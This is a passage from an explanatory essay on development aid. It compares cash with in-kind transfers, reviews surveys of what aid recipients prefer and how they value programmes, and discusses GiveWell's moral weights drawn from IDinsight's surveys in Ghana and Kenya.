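A target is fairly safe when staff can hardly raise the number without also achieving the goal. Vaccination nearly meets this condition, because a vaccine can protect a child even if the nurse cares only about her quota. Chatterjee reports that over 87% of Indian children aged 12–23 months are now fully immunised, and it is reasonable to treat this as good news, though somebody still has to check that nurses gave the doses they recorded. The number of latrines built does not meet the condition, because an official can build a latrine that nobody wants.

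The number of people who use a latrine would be a much better target than the number of latrines, but it is easier to fake. If the official who built the latrines asks who uses them, villagers may say out of politeness that everyone does. Someone with no stake in the answer should ask instead, about each person separately, and should return some years later, when facilities that weren't maintained have had time to fail.

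Even a well-chosen target can do harm where conditions change quickly, because it commits staff to a plan that may already have failed. In those conditions, an agency would do better to use the figures to find problems, without tying anyone's pay or promotion to them. People don't always need a reward to improve the figures. Casey reports on an experiment covering 3,000 Indonesian villages, in which communities received grants to improve health and schooling. After 30 months they had made substantial progress on all 12 of the programme's measures, even where better figures earned them no extra money.

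## Do recipients want cash or goods, and which serves them better?

When the Indian government built a latrine for a family, it had to guess that someone in the house would use it. It could have given the family the 10,000 rupees instead and let them decide how to spend the money. Economists have long favoured cash for this reason. But Gadenne and Singhal (2025) note that most of the world's social protection still takes the form of goods, services or vouchers, and that recipients in several countries have said they want it in that form.

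### Rice or the price of rice

Aid given as goods or services is an in-kind transfer. The usual way of comparing it with cash goes back to the economist Herman Southworth in 1945. Suppose a family has $60 a month, buys 20 kg of rice at $1 a kilo, and spends the other $40 on everything else. It would spend a fifth of any extra money on rice.

| Monthly aid | Rice the family has | Spending on everything else |
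|---|---|---|
| None | 20 kg | $40 |
| $10 in cash | 22 kg | $48 |
| 10 kg of rice | 22 kg | $48 |
| $30 in cash | 26 kg | $64 |
| 30 kg of rice | 30 kg | $60 |

A gift of 10 kg of rice has the same effect as $10 in cash, because the family then buys only 12 kg and spends the savings on other things. Economists call such a gift infra-marginal.

A gift of 30 kg of rice is extra-marginal, meaning it is more than the family would buy if it had the $30 in cash. The family would rather have $4 worth of other goods than the last 4 kg. If it can sell those 4 kg only at half price, it gets $2 and ends up about $2 worse off than with cash. The donor spent that $2 without benefiting the family, which economists call a deadweight loss.

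A gift of rice is as good as cash if the family would buy at least that much rice after receiving the cash instead. A gift of 22 kg is more than the family buys now, but with an extra $22 it would buy 24.4 kg, so the gift is still as good as cash.

In this model, goods are never better than cash of equal value and are sometimes worse. Cash is also usually cheaper to deliver. The economist Lester Thurow concluded in 1974 that anyone who proposes restricted aid should have to justify it.

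### Why goods might still be better

The model assumes that the price of rice stays at $1 per kg. If it doubles, $30 in cash buys only 15 kg, half of what someone given a 30 kg sack receives. Food aid can therefore work as insurance. *In-kind transfers as insurance*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, shows that it does if prices tend to be high when people most need extra income, and finds that this is true of poor households in India.

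Cash can also raise prices, because it gives people more to spend without bringing more food into the village. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) compared Mexican villages that received boxes of food, cash or nothing. The boxes lowered the local price of the foods in them by about 4%, while cash hardly changed prices. In poorer and more remote villages, prices were about 5% lower with food than with cash. The paper estimated that lower prices there were worth an extra 14% of the aid's value to shoppers. That estimate is very uncertain, and lower prices hurt villagers who sell food.

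To use cash, a family also needs a market it can reach. Someone who lives 20 km from one may lose a day buying grain, and an old or disabled person may not be able to go at all.

Goods can also help a programme reach the poor without a formula or a village meeting to select them. Nearly everyone would queue for $30, but a prosperous trader may not queue for coarse grain. But this works only if the goods are unattractive, so poor people get something they like less.

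The best data, from a large Ethiopian programme, offer little support for the common claims that cash is easier to steal and that relatives will ask for a share of it. In 2014, 0.4% of people who received food and 0.5% of those who received cash said someone had stolen their payment on the way home. When a later survey asked people why they wanted food, only about 3% mentioned pressure to share.

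Finally, the donor may have aims that the family doesn't share. A latrine also benefits the neighbours, but a family has little reason to consider that when deciding how to spend its money. Some donors care more about what children eat than about what their parents would like to buy. Other motives are harder to defend. *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State* describes an American experiment in which many people wanted to limit what welfare recipients could choose, mostly for reasons unrelated to the recipients' welfare. They also misjudged what recipients preferred, so their limits were tighter than they intended.

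### What people say they want

The most quoted figure in favour of cash comes from GiveDirectly, the charity that gave the cash in the Bangladeshi study of phone records. Its staff phoned a random sample of 428 of its recipients in Kenya, and 95% said they would rather have cash than goods or services. But these people had just received money from the charity that was calling them. Some may have chosen cash out of politeness, and others may have feared that a different answer would put future payments at risk.

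People also tend to prefer whatever they already receive. In an experiment in Ecuador, 77% of people who received cash wanted all their aid in cash, while 55% of those who received food wanted it all in food. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of what Kenyans in general would choose.

The reasons people gave to GiveDirectly are more useful than the percentage. One man had also received a pig pen from another charity, and said that if he had wanted a pig pen he would have bought one. Others said they would be ashamed to ask a charity for underwear or a blanket. A needs assessment could easily miss these items, but people with cash can buy them without telling anyone.

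Recipients of Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme mostly wanted food. The programme serves about eight million people, most of whom work on public projects in return for cash or grain. *Payment modality preferences* (Hirvonen and Hoddinott, 2018) used five rounds of a survey that asked households what share of their payment they would like in each form.

| | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
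|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All food | 37% | 60% | 46% | 44% | 40% |
| Some of each | 46% | 30% | 42% | 47% | 48% |
| All cash | 17% | 9% | 12% | 9% | 12% |

Most payments were in cash, so these people weren't just asking for what they already had. Food was also harder to collect. In 2014 the typical walk to a food distribution point took two hours, compared with one hour for cash, and 29% of people collecting food had to sleep there.

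The jump in 2008 came when food prices rose sharply. The government raised the daily wage from 6 to 8 birr, but the new wage bought only about half as much grain as before. Households were also somewhat more likely to want food if they often went hungry or lived more than 3 km from a market or bank.

In 2018 a new survey asked people why they wanted food or cash. Among those who wanted at least some food, 59% said the cash payment wouldn't buy the same amount of grain. Among those who wanted at least some cash, 51% said cash would buy more. Most people in both groups were choosing whichever they thought was worth more, which is consistent with the textbook model. The 22% of those wanting food who said cash is too easily misused fit the model less well. They seem to have wanted food partly because it limited what they, or someone else in the family, could do with it.

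Hirvonen and Hoddinott also cite an Indian survey by the economist Reetika Khera, in which 67% of respondents preferred food to cash. People who couldn't read were more likely to want food, but distance to a market made no difference, unlike in Ethiopia. One woman told Khera that she would choose rice even over 100,000 rupees. An agency that took her literally would badly overestimate the value of rice, but she was clearly worried about something that a comparison of prices leaves out. Another respondent said that cash would go on alcohol, whereas everyone in the family would eat the rice.

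More recent evidence comes from Sudan, where war has driven more than nine million people from their homes since April 2023. *Who prefers What?* (Abushama, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,275 displaced couples between July and September 2025. Of the respondents, 51% wanted cash, 23% wanted goods and 26% wanted a mixture. About two thirds of those who chose cash wanted the freedom to decide, and nearly half of those who chose goods mentioned high food prices.

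People also tended to prefer the kind of aid they felt able to keep safe. Those who were extremely confident that they could keep cash safe were 26 percentage points more likely to want cash than people with no such confidence. Those who were extremely confident about storing goods were 21 points more likely to want goods. A displaced family may therefore ask for food only because it has no safe place to keep money.

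### Choosing between rice and rupees

All of these surveys asked people what they would like without making them give anything up. In *Deadweight Losses or Gains from In-kind Transfers*, Abbink, Datt and colleagues (2024) offered people in Nashik, a city in western India, a real choice between rice and cash. They visited 250 households in ten slums and usually spoke to the person who bought the rice, nearly always a woman. Each respondent made nine choices between 5 kg of rice, worth 160 rupees in local shops, and an amount of cash that rose from 50 to 500 rupees. She then drew one of the nine amounts from a bag and received the rice or the cash, depending on which she had chosen at that amount. The team repeated this three times during 2019.

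Every household already bought at least 5 kg of rice a month, so the gift was no more than it would have bought anyway. Households could redeem vouchers for rice or cash at the same local shop, so both options required the same travel. The textbook model predicts that everyone would take the rice when the alternative was 150 rupees and the cash when it was 200.

Only 17% of the responses fitted this prediction. On average, women valued the rice at 179 rupees, 19 more than its shop price. Abbink and colleagues call this a deadweight gain.

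The women's valuations varied widely, however. In 55% of cases the woman valued the rice at less than 150 rupees, and in 29% she valued it at more than 200. The gain depends on the 14% of cases in which she chose rice every time, even over 500 rupees. Abbink and colleagues counted these as 550 rupees, which may be too low. Without these cases the average would be about 119 rupees, well below the shop price. Their share fell from 19% in the first round to 7% in the third, perhaps because people came to understand the choices better.

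The clearest difference was between women in different kinds of household. Those in households headed by a man valued the rice at 190 rupees on average, and those in households headed by a woman valued it at 151. Abbink and colleagues explain this by who controls the money. Suppose a wife buys the family's food from her own share of the budget, and her husband takes a fifth of any cash that comes in. Free rice saves her the full 160 rupees. To be as well off with cash, she would need

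160 / 0.8 = 200 rupees.

The less of the money she controls, the more cash she would need in place of the rice. Her choice may be good for her and her children, but it doesn't show that the household as a whole gains. By the same reasoning, her husband would prefer any amount of cash to the rice.

This explanation fits the difference between the households but can't explain most of the answers. Even a woman who controls all the money should value the rice at 160 rupees, yet more than half valued it at under 150. They may have needed cash that day or expected the rice to be of poor quality.

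The Sudanese survey, which did interview both spouses, found a similar pattern. Wives were about 7 percentage points more likely than their husbands to want goods. Women who lived with a husband were about 10 points more likely to want goods than women who didn't. The gap between spouses was especially wide in the state of Gedaref, where 74% of husbands but only 49% of wives wanted cash. Abushama, Nigus and colleagues (2025), in *Intrahousehold preferences for humanitarian assistance*, also found signs that people who had trouble controlling their spending were more likely to want goods.

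### Whether people collect it

People may turn down aid if accepting it makes them feel ashamed. *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?* (Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, 2024) tested this with 500 people who were short of food in Kibera, a poor part of Nairobi. Half were invited to collect groceries and half to collect money for food, each worth 600 shillings, or about $5. About 88% of those offered groceries came, compared with 80% of those offered money. People offered groceries were also more satisfied, and more of them used words such as "respected" or "cared for" to describe how the offer made them feel.

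Kassirer and colleagues think that food feels like something a community shares, while money feels like payment, which is uncomfortable for someone with nothing to offer in return. In online experiments, Americans who imagined being short of food were also less willing to accept money than groceries from a charity. The difference disappeared when the help came from the government, perhaps because people pay taxes and feel they are getting something back.

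The Kenyan result may have another explanation. Nobody knew how much food or money was on offer until the day of collection, so some people may have expected a sum too small to be worth the trip. Only six people in the money group mentioned anything like shame, although others may not have wanted to admit it to the organisation that was helping them. GiveDirectly's recipients in Kenya described almost the opposite feeling. One man said he was proud to walk with his wife to collect their money. GiveDirectly typically gives around $1,000, which can change a family's life, and people may find it easier to feel proud of that than of $5.

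### What each kind of aid achieves

Even if people prefer one form of aid, the other might do them more good. In *Testing Paternalism*, Cunha (2012) examined this in about 200 villages in rural Mexico. The government randomly assigned each village to receive cash, monthly boxes of food, or nothing. Officials had chosen the ten items in each box, including beans, rice, oil and fortified milk powder, to improve people's diets.

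Households would have bought more food than the box contained anyway, so their total food consumption rose by about the same amount with either form of aid. But the box left them with more milk powder than they would have bought, and they cut back on similar foods. Children in the villages that received boxes got more iron and zinc, probably from the milk. After a year, though, there was hardly any difference in their height, weight, anaemia or sickness. The boxes cost at least 18% more to administer than the cash.

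Families who received cash spent very little of it on alcohol, tobacco or junk food, and most of it on nutritious food such as fruit and vegetables. This weakens the usual paternalistic argument for goods, but the people in Ethiopia and India who feared misuse may still have been right about their own families.

*Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared cash with a much more elaborate programme in Rwanda. Gikuriro ("well-growing child"), which USAID helped develop, taught families about nutrition, farming and hygiene, gave out seeds and small livestock, and set up savings groups. It cost $142 per eligible household. McIntosh and Zeitlin estimated that a household taking part in everything would have received about $70 worth of training and materials, only $5 of it in materials.

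The researchers randomly assigned 248 villages to Gikuriro, cash or no programme. They couldn't know in advance exactly what Gikuriro would cost, so they varied the size of the cash grants around their best guess. They then used the results to estimate what grants of exactly the same cost as Gikuriro would have achieved. Some villages received much larger grants, costing $567 per household.

After 13 months, Gikuriro had increased people's savings but hadn't improved children's growth, diets or anaemia. Cash grants that cost the same didn't improve children's nutrition either, but families who received them consumed more, paid off debts and bought more assets. The larger cash grant improved diets, reduced child deaths and increased several measures of children's growth by about 0.1 standard deviations.

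The trial shows that a complicated programme designed by experts achieved less for most families than giving them the same money would have done. It does not show that cash is the better way to feed children. Nobody tested a version of Gikuriro that cost $567, and a nutrition programme in Kenya produced growth gains about as large as those from the big cash grant. Thirteen months is also a short time, and many families had received their cash before Gikuriro was fully under way. GiveDirectly, which made the payments, had also handed out a leaflet on child nutrition, so the trial did not test cash alone.

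The economists Christopher Blattman and Paul Niehaus have proposed using cash as a benchmark in this way for aid in general. They compare cash to an index fund, a cheap investment that follows the market. A donor who pays for trainers and vehicles should expect better results than cash would give, just as an investor who pays a fund manager expects better returns than the index.

A programme is harder to compare with cash when the two improve different things. In Rwanda, for example, someone has to decide whether higher savings are worth more than higher consumption. The economist Jeremy Shapiro has asked recipients to make such judgements themselves, for 14 programmes. Cash is also a poor benchmark for a vaccine or a latrine if researchers measure only the effects on the family that receives it, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

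Cash has a strong record. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) combines 115 studies of 72 programmes in poorer countries. It reports clear average improvements in ten of thirteen outcomes, including consumption, income, school enrolment and psychological wellbeing. Recipients worked slightly more, contrary to the fear that free money makes people idle. In an earlier version of the analysis, effects after 18 months were about 40% as large as earlier effects, although they grew in programmes still making payments.

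But these studies compared people who received cash with people who received little or none, so they can't show whether cash is better than goods. McIntosh and Zeitlin report that in trials that did compare the two, food tended to add more calories, while cash tended to make diets more varied. J-PAL's *Giving cash in humanitarian crises* reports that cash and vouchers often work as well as goods or better, and cost less.

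Rapid inflation is an important exception. In *Cash Transfers and High Food Prices*, Sabates-Wheeler and Devereux followed households in the Ethiopian programme from 2006 to 2008. Income and livestock grew faster in households that received food, or a mixture of food and cash, than in those that received only cash. The payments weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the households may explain part of this. Still, it suggests that the many people who switched to wanting food in 2008 had judged their situation well.

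### Asking a better question

Recipients don't always prefer cash. In Ethiopia, barely one household in ten wanted only cash in most years. But donors don't always know better what recipients need, either. In Mexico, officials chose ten foods carefully, and children were hardly any healthier for it. What people want depends heavily on what the payment will buy, whether there is a shop nearby, and whether they trust themselves, their families and the agency with the money. Distrust of the agency can also be a reason not to want goods. Estimates of how much grain leaked from India's public food system onto the open market in 2011–12 range from 35% to 47%.

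Because preferences depend on these things, an agency that asks "cash or food?" may learn little more than which one is currently worth more. It could instead ask about specific amounts, as the team in Nashik did, or change the conditions and ask again. Ethiopia's government and its donors would prefer to pay in cash, which is cheaper to deliver. Hirvonen and Hoddinott suggest that more recipients would also prefer cash if the payments kept up with food prices and people could reach markets and banks more easily.

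An agency also has to ask more than once, since the share of Ethiopian households that wanted only food rose from 37% to 60% in two years. As with latrines, it also has to ask more than one person in each home. Among displaced families in Gedaref, three quarters of husbands wanted cash, but half of the wives wanted something else.

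## Can surveys measure what recipients value most?

A family can tell an aid agency whether it would rather have rice or cash. It is harder for the agency to choose between bed nets in one district and cash in another, because nets mostly prevent deaths and cash mostly raises incomes. Researchers have tried to make such comparisons by asking recipients how much each outcome is worth to them.

### Three kinds of question

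Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Researchers trust an answer more when it affects what the person actually gets. Suppose an interviewer offers a Kenyan farmer a 50 kg bag of fertiliser and asks how much cash would be just as good. She says 3,000 shillings. The interviewer then draws an amount at random. If it is above 3,000, she gets that amount in cash, and if it is below, she gets the fertiliser.

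Her best strategy is to be honest. If she says 4,000 and the interviewer draws 3,500, she gets fertiliser worth only 3,000 to her instead of 3,500 in cash. If she says 2,000 and the interviewer draws 2,500, she gets 2,500 in cash instead of fertiliser worth 3,000 to her. The choices between rice and cash in Nashik worked on the same principle.

It is much harder to attach real stakes to a lower risk of dying. The research organisation IDinsight tried to estimate how much Kenyans valued their safety by asking what they would pay for health products. But people gave the shop price of familiar products and didn't trust unfamiliar ones.

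Contingent valuation avoids this by asking about an imaginary purchase. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) describes one such question from a survey in Ghana and Kenya. The interviewer asks people to imagine a new disease that will kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that cuts this to 15, then asks how much they would pay for the medicine in small instalments over the ten years. If 1,000 people would each pay $200, they would spend $200,000 in total to prevent five deaths, or $40,000 per death averted. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and it reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

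In a choice experiment, people choose between packages instead of naming a price. In IDinsight's version, Programme A saves the lives of six young children in the respondent's community and gives $1,000 to each of five very poor families. Programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 to each of a larger number of families. If a respondent chooses A when B would pay 35 families, but B when it would pay 45, she values the sixth child's life at between 30 and 40 cash transfers, or $30,000 to $40,000. She doesn't have to understand small probabilities or think about what she can afford, but she has to imagine running an aid budget.

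### Fourteen programmes in Kenya

Shapiro's *Exploring Recipient Preferences and Allocation Mechanisms in the Distribution of Development Aid* used questions with real stakes to measure how much likely recipients valued 14 common programmes. Valuations varied widely between programmes and between people considering the same programme. Poorer people didn't give consistently higher valuations, and perceived need for a programme didn't predict how much someone valued it. So a formula that finds the poorest households would do little to find the people who most want a particular programme.

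Aid professionals may not be much help either. An early summary of the project in the AEA RCT Registry (2018), a public register of experiments, compares the valuations of about 800 low-income Kenyans with those of people working in development. Both groups valued some programmes at less than they cost to deliver, but not always the same ones. They broadly agreed on the ranking of categories such as public and private goods, but disagreed about specific programmes.

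Shapiro then simulated two ways of spending an aid budget, dividing it as cash or letting people vote on a programme. He compared their recipient surplus, which is roughly how much more the aid is worth to recipients than it costs. If people could buy everything they wanted with cash, including by pooling it for things they share, cash did considerably better than voting. This makes sense because valuations vary so much, and a vote gives everyone the same programme while cash lets each household buy what it values most.

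But a household can't buy part of a borehole, and people may not manage to pool their money. Suppose a borehole costs $2,000 and each of a village's 100 households values it at $50, or $5,000 in total. With a budget of $1,000, the village can't afford the borehole, and villagers might vote for a farming course that they value at only $600 in total. Giving each household $10 in cash would be better. With a budget of $2,000, villagers can vote for the borehole, while cash would give each household $20, which isn't enough to buy a borehole on its own. In Shapiro's simulation, when cash couldn't buy public goods and some services, it could still do better than voting at very low budgets, but voting did better as budgets grew.

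Whether a real vote would do as well depends on who draws up the options, as Olken found in Indonesia. The simulation also relies on the valuations being right, which a companion study gives reason to doubt.

### Do people stick to their answers?

Shapiro, Jang and Owsley (2020), in *The unreliability of value elicitation methods in valuing development interventions*, asked 793 low-income Kenyans to value 18 programmes. They randomly assigned each person to one of six ways of asking, including a purely hypothetical question. Later, a different interviewer offered each person a choice between one of the programmes and an amount of cash, and the person received whichever they chose.

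Only 40% of people made the choice their earlier answer implied, fewer than if they had chosen by coin toss. Random mistakes can't explain this, because most of the mismatches were in the same direction. People's answers implied that about 70% would choose the programme, but 80% took the cash. Those who took it accepted an average of 1,655 shillings in place of programmes they had valued at 3,500. A recent financial shock didn't explain the difference.

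The random draw, which had real stakes, produced about the same valuations as the hypothetical question, and people were no more likely to stick to them. When researchers used a fixed list of rising cash amounts, about 60% of people still wanted the programme at the highest amount, so the average valuation depended on where the researchers had ended the list.

If people generally overstate what programmes are worth compared with cash, Shapiro's simulation is probably too favourable to voting. Noise in the answers could also partly explain why valuations didn't follow poverty or need, since noise weakens correlations.

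Shapiro and colleagues advise agencies not to use such valuations to set prices or to decide whether a programme is worth its cost. They think agencies can still use them to rank programmes, because people should overstate the value of every programme by a similar amount. Part of their experiment casts doubt on this. They told some people in advance that their answer about soap and water-treatment supplies was the one that would count. These people valued the supplies about 15% more highly than others did, and were at least 20 percentage points less likely to stick to their valuation.

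The researchers suspect that people thought the announcement meant the team was promoting soap, and answered accordingly. Some people may instead have misunderstood the method and thought that a high answer would get them more. The test covered only one product, but if an interviewer's apparent enthusiasm can raise the value people place on one programme, it can also change how they rank several. Shapiro and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi on how the presence of a foreigner affects behaviour in experiments.

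The villagers in the Kribhco project asked for what they thought the project could supply, which might have helped them get it. People may also answer to please an interviewer, even when the only benefit is an easier conversation. This is a particular danger when the interviewer asks whether to save a child or hand out money.

### Trading lives against income

GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities to donors, directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024. It compares programmes using moral weights, which are numbers for how much it values one outcome relative to another. A weight of 1 is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. If preventing a death has a weight of 100, GiveWell considers it as good as doubling 100 people's consumption for a year.

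Until 2019, GiveWell asked its staff for their own weights and used the median. Staff had thought hard about these trade-offs, but few studies had asked people in poor countries how they would make them. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents consumed about $300 worth of goods a year, and 44% could read and write. IDinsight identified them using a wealth ranking by community leaders and a short poverty questionnaire, much like the hybrid method in Indonesia.

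GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that people would pay an average of $204 for a medicine that reduced a young child's risk of dying by 5 in 1,000, which implies a value of $40,763 for a child's life. The figure for people aged five or over was $33,798. The choice experiment gave $91,049 for a child under five and $47,644 for an older person. IDinsight converted these figures into moral weights by dividing them by $286, the estimated cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

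| Averting the death of | GiveWell staff, August 2019 | Medicine question | Choice experiment | GiveWell, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child under five | 48 | 143 | 318 | 100 |
| An older person | 85 | 118 | 167 | 100 |

Under both methods, respondents gave more weight to averting deaths than staff had. They also valued the lives of young children above those of older people, whereas staff had done the reverse. The exact numbers are much less reliable than these overall patterns.

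The medicine question requires people to understand small risks, and only 34% could say at first that 1 in 100 is a bigger risk than 2 in 1,000. IDinsight explained such questions with pictures and based its estimates on the 62% of people who passed some simpler tests. Even so, the value of a life implied by their answers depended heavily on the size of the risk reduction they were asked about. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that adults who were first asked about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 said they would pay an average of $452 for themselves, in dollars adjusted for local prices, while those first asked about 10 in 1,000 said $668. The second group was offered twice the protection but would pay only 48% more, so the implied value of a life fell from about $90,000 to about $67,000.

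In a small earlier pilot, people would pay only about twice as much for a medicine that was 30 times as effective. A survey that used the larger reduction in the risk of death would therefore have valued a life at about a fifteenth as much. IDinsight chose a reduction of 5 in 1,000 so that its results would be comparable with other studies. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend partly on a convention.

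People who wouldn't trade at all were a problem for the choice experiment. About 38%, whom researchers call never-switchers, always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was giving $1,000 to each of 10,000 families ($10 million in total). Another 8% always chose the cash, and 54% switched at some point.

The share of never-switchers was 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana. The estimated value of a child's life differed even more, at $14,499 in Kenya and $200,877 in Ghana. GiveWell would have given a young child's life a weight of about 51 using only the Kenyan answers, almost exactly what its staff already used, and about 702 using only the Ghanaian answers. Both dollar estimates are too imprecise to mean much, because the standard error was $67,173 in Kenya and over $1.3 million in Ghana. With the medicine question, the two countries' values for young children differed by a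 factor of only about 1.6.

The choice experiment also produced a negative value for people over 40, implying that their deaths would benefit the community. IDinsight doubted that most people believed this. Respondents picked the over-40s least often when choosing between age groups, and the statistical model may have turned that low priority into a negative value.

### Confusion or a moral view?

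If never-switchers misunderstood the question, researchers could explain it better or leave them out. But if they believe that nobody should trade a life for money, leaving them out would ignore more than a third of the people whose values GiveWell wanted to learn.

Many of them do seem to have held such a view. One woman in Migori, Kenya, told the team that life "cannot be valued using cash", and others appealed to religious duty. Over 95% of respondents passed a check in which one programme was plainly better than the other, so few were choosing at random. A person can also understand a question and still think it has no answer in dollars.

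But some people preferred saving lives for reasons that had little to do with life being priceless. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) describes Patience, a 49-year-old Ghanaian who would spend $10,000 on bed nets and none on cash transfers. She thought people would waste the money on alcohol and food, and admitted she might waste it too. If she expects cash to do little good, offering more of it may not change her mind. Evidence from Mexico and elsewhere suggests she may be wrong about how people spend cash, but that is a disagreement about facts rather than values.

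Ali, a night guard in Kenya, preferred cash transfers to bed nets and said poverty is "a disease that is worse than malaria". But when the interviewer asked him to choose between saving one very sick child and helping the rest of the child's poor family, he chose the child. His own daughter had died the year before. Someone who read only his answer about the sick child could have wrongly concluded that he would never put income first.

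Respondents may also have found the extreme offers hard to take seriously. Many villages have fewer than 10,000 families, so a respondent told that B would pay that many families in her community may have stopped treating the question as a real choice. She may also have worried that the interviewer would think her callous for choosing money over a child's life.

In 2025 IDinsight tested whether better questions would help. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes the plan to run several pilots of fewer than 20 people each, then larger ones of 100 people each in two countries. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports the results from Kenya and India.

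The team asked people to explain the question back to the interviewer and to say how sure they were of their answers. It gave them time to think and warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. It also offered rewards for predicting what others would choose, and tried a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. None of these remedies made answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still never switched, similar to the 24% six years earlier.

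The similarity suggests that never-switching isn't peculiar to one survey, but the pilots were too small to show much more. If the Kenyan pilot reached its planned 100 people, a result of one quarter means the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33%. The pilots could therefore have missed a remedy that persuaded a few people in every hundred to engage with the trade-off.

In its new questions about contraception, IDinsight asked people to choose between cash for poor families and access to family planning for a young woman. Nearly everyone said they would choose family planning however much cash the families would get. This is probably because people dislike choosing an option that leaves someone without help, however much good it does for others, since it is hard to believe that almost everyone values contraception above any amount of money. The same reluctance probably explains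 some of the cases where people never switched in the questions about children's lives.

Never-switchers seem to include people with a firm moral rule, people who distrust cash and people reacting to the question. Researchers could separate these groups by asking each person what would change their mind. Someone who distrusts cash might accept a programme that raised incomes by other means, such as providing fertiliser, but someone with a firm moral rule would refuse that too.

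A moral weight has to be a finite number, so it can't record a firm rule. But the rule still shows which programme the person would fund first. An agency could respect it by counting how many people would choose each programme at the costs the agency faces. GiveWell's 2019 page describes a donor with $3,000, who could either avert one death from malaria or roughly double the annual consumption of three very poor households. About half of the people who switched valued a child's life at more than $30,000, and together with the never-switchers they made up about 65% of the sample. Even if all of them had overstated the value of a life tenfold, most respondents would still have preferred to avert the death.

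People's behavior gives a different impression from their survey answers. In the Kenyan water trials, people often stopped using chlorine even when it was free or cheap, and GiveWell notes that poor people are generally willing to pay little for preventive medicine. They may value their health less than they told IDinsight. They may equally not know how much the products reduce their risk, in which case their choices are a poor guide to how much they value being alive.

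IDinsight now recommends going back to the medicine question from 2019 and suggests trying group discussions borrowed from participatory development. Discussion would give people more time to think about an unfamiliar question. But someone reluctant to choose money over a child's life in front of an interviewer may be even more reluctant in front of her neighbours.

### How much say recipients have

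After the 2019 survey, GiveWell raised its weight for averting a young child's death from 48 to 100, and its weight for an older person's from 85 to 100. For children, the new weight is a little over halfway from the staff's weight to the result of the medicine question, but only about a fifth of the way to the result of the choice experiment. GiveWell chose a round number rather than calculating an average, treated all deaths equally because it was so uncertain, and said that other arguments for valuing health more had also influenced it.

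IDinsight and GiveWell describe the survey's effect differently. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* says recipients' preferences led GiveWell to give more to health charities, and suggests GiveWell might be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. But GiveWell said at the time that the new weights had no major effect on how it recommended dividing money between charities in 2019. Other plausible weights wouldn't have changed its plans much either.

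In 2020 GiveWell also asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they valued averting deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust the flat weight of 100. According to GiveWell (2025), averting a death now counts for 84 for a newborn, 134 at age five, 86 at forty and 12 over eighty. GiveWell turned to donors partly because IDinsight's survey had treated all children under five as one group, and many of the programmes GiveWell funds prevent deaths in infancy. It acknowledges that the donors knew little about recipients' lives and weren't very diverse. It could have asked recipients about newborns too, although that would have taken longer and cost more.

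GiveWell has better reasons for not simply adopting the survey's numbers. The answers changed with the wording, and some respondents relied on moral principles that GiveWell doesn't share. People can also be wrong about what would improve their lives. But staff and donors would struggle with many of the same questions, and nobody has shown that their answers are more consistent. GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory and says it rests on a series of ad hoc projects.

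The weights could matter more in future. GiveWell says some programmes that raise incomes might become cost-effective enough to fund if it doubled the value it places on consumption. In early 2025 it estimated a 70% chance that it would fund a follow-up survey, but only a 15% chance that such a survey would change the relative weight of children's lives and consumption by more than half. After the pilots, IDinsight wrote that GiveWell was preparing to ask about these preferences again in upcoming surveys.

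Even with a perfect survey, GiveWell's staff would still have to decide which outcomes people can choose between. In 2019 the main choice was between saving lives and raising incomes. After his interviewer added a third option, deworming pills for schoolchildren, Ali moved all $10,000 from cash to the pills. He had left school early because his family couldn't pay the fees, and he thought education mattered more than anything else on offer.

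## What if people do not want what would benefit them?

Ali chose deworming pills for other people's children, but parents may not buy the same pills for their own. When a charity in western Kenya began charging families about 30 cents a child, the number of children treated fell by 80% (Kremer and Miguel, 2007, *The Illusion of Sustainability*). An agency that thinks the pills are good for children has to decide how much the parents' refusal should count, which depends partly on why it is trying to find out what people want.

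### Three reasons to ask

One reason to ask people what they want is that they may know better than an expert what would help them. A farmer, for example, knows her soil and how her last chickens died. Another reason is respect for the person affected. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help has to ask the patient, because it is the patient's body. The third reason is that asking makes a shared decision more legitimate. When a decision affects a whole village, people have more reason to accept it if they had a say, as Olken's study of village votes suggests.

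If people are bad at predicting what will help them, that weakens only the first reason. The surgeon would still need the patient's consent even if patients' guesses about their recovery were worthless.

The three reasons also call for different ways of asking. To predict what will help, an agency can survey a few hundred people and apply the results to everyone else. To show respect, it has to ask each person whose life it wants to change, and let her refuse. To make the decision legitimate, it has to give the people affected a real chance to change it. An agency can therefore learn a lot from a good sample survey without showing respect to the villagers it didn't ask or giving them a say in the decision.

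### Shapiro's experiment

In *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, Shapiro (2019) tested the case for prediction with 3,008 adults in Makueni, a poor farming county in Kenya. Interviewers asked each person how much cash would make them as well off as each of three programmes: six sessions of farm training, a package of seed and fertiliser for maize or cabbages, and 25 vaccinated chicks with some feed. Shapiro then randomly assigned each person either one of the programmes or its cost in cash.

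Most people valued the programmes at far more than they cost. The figures are in Kenyan shillings, at about 100 to the dollar.

| Programme | Cost | Median valuation | Average valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
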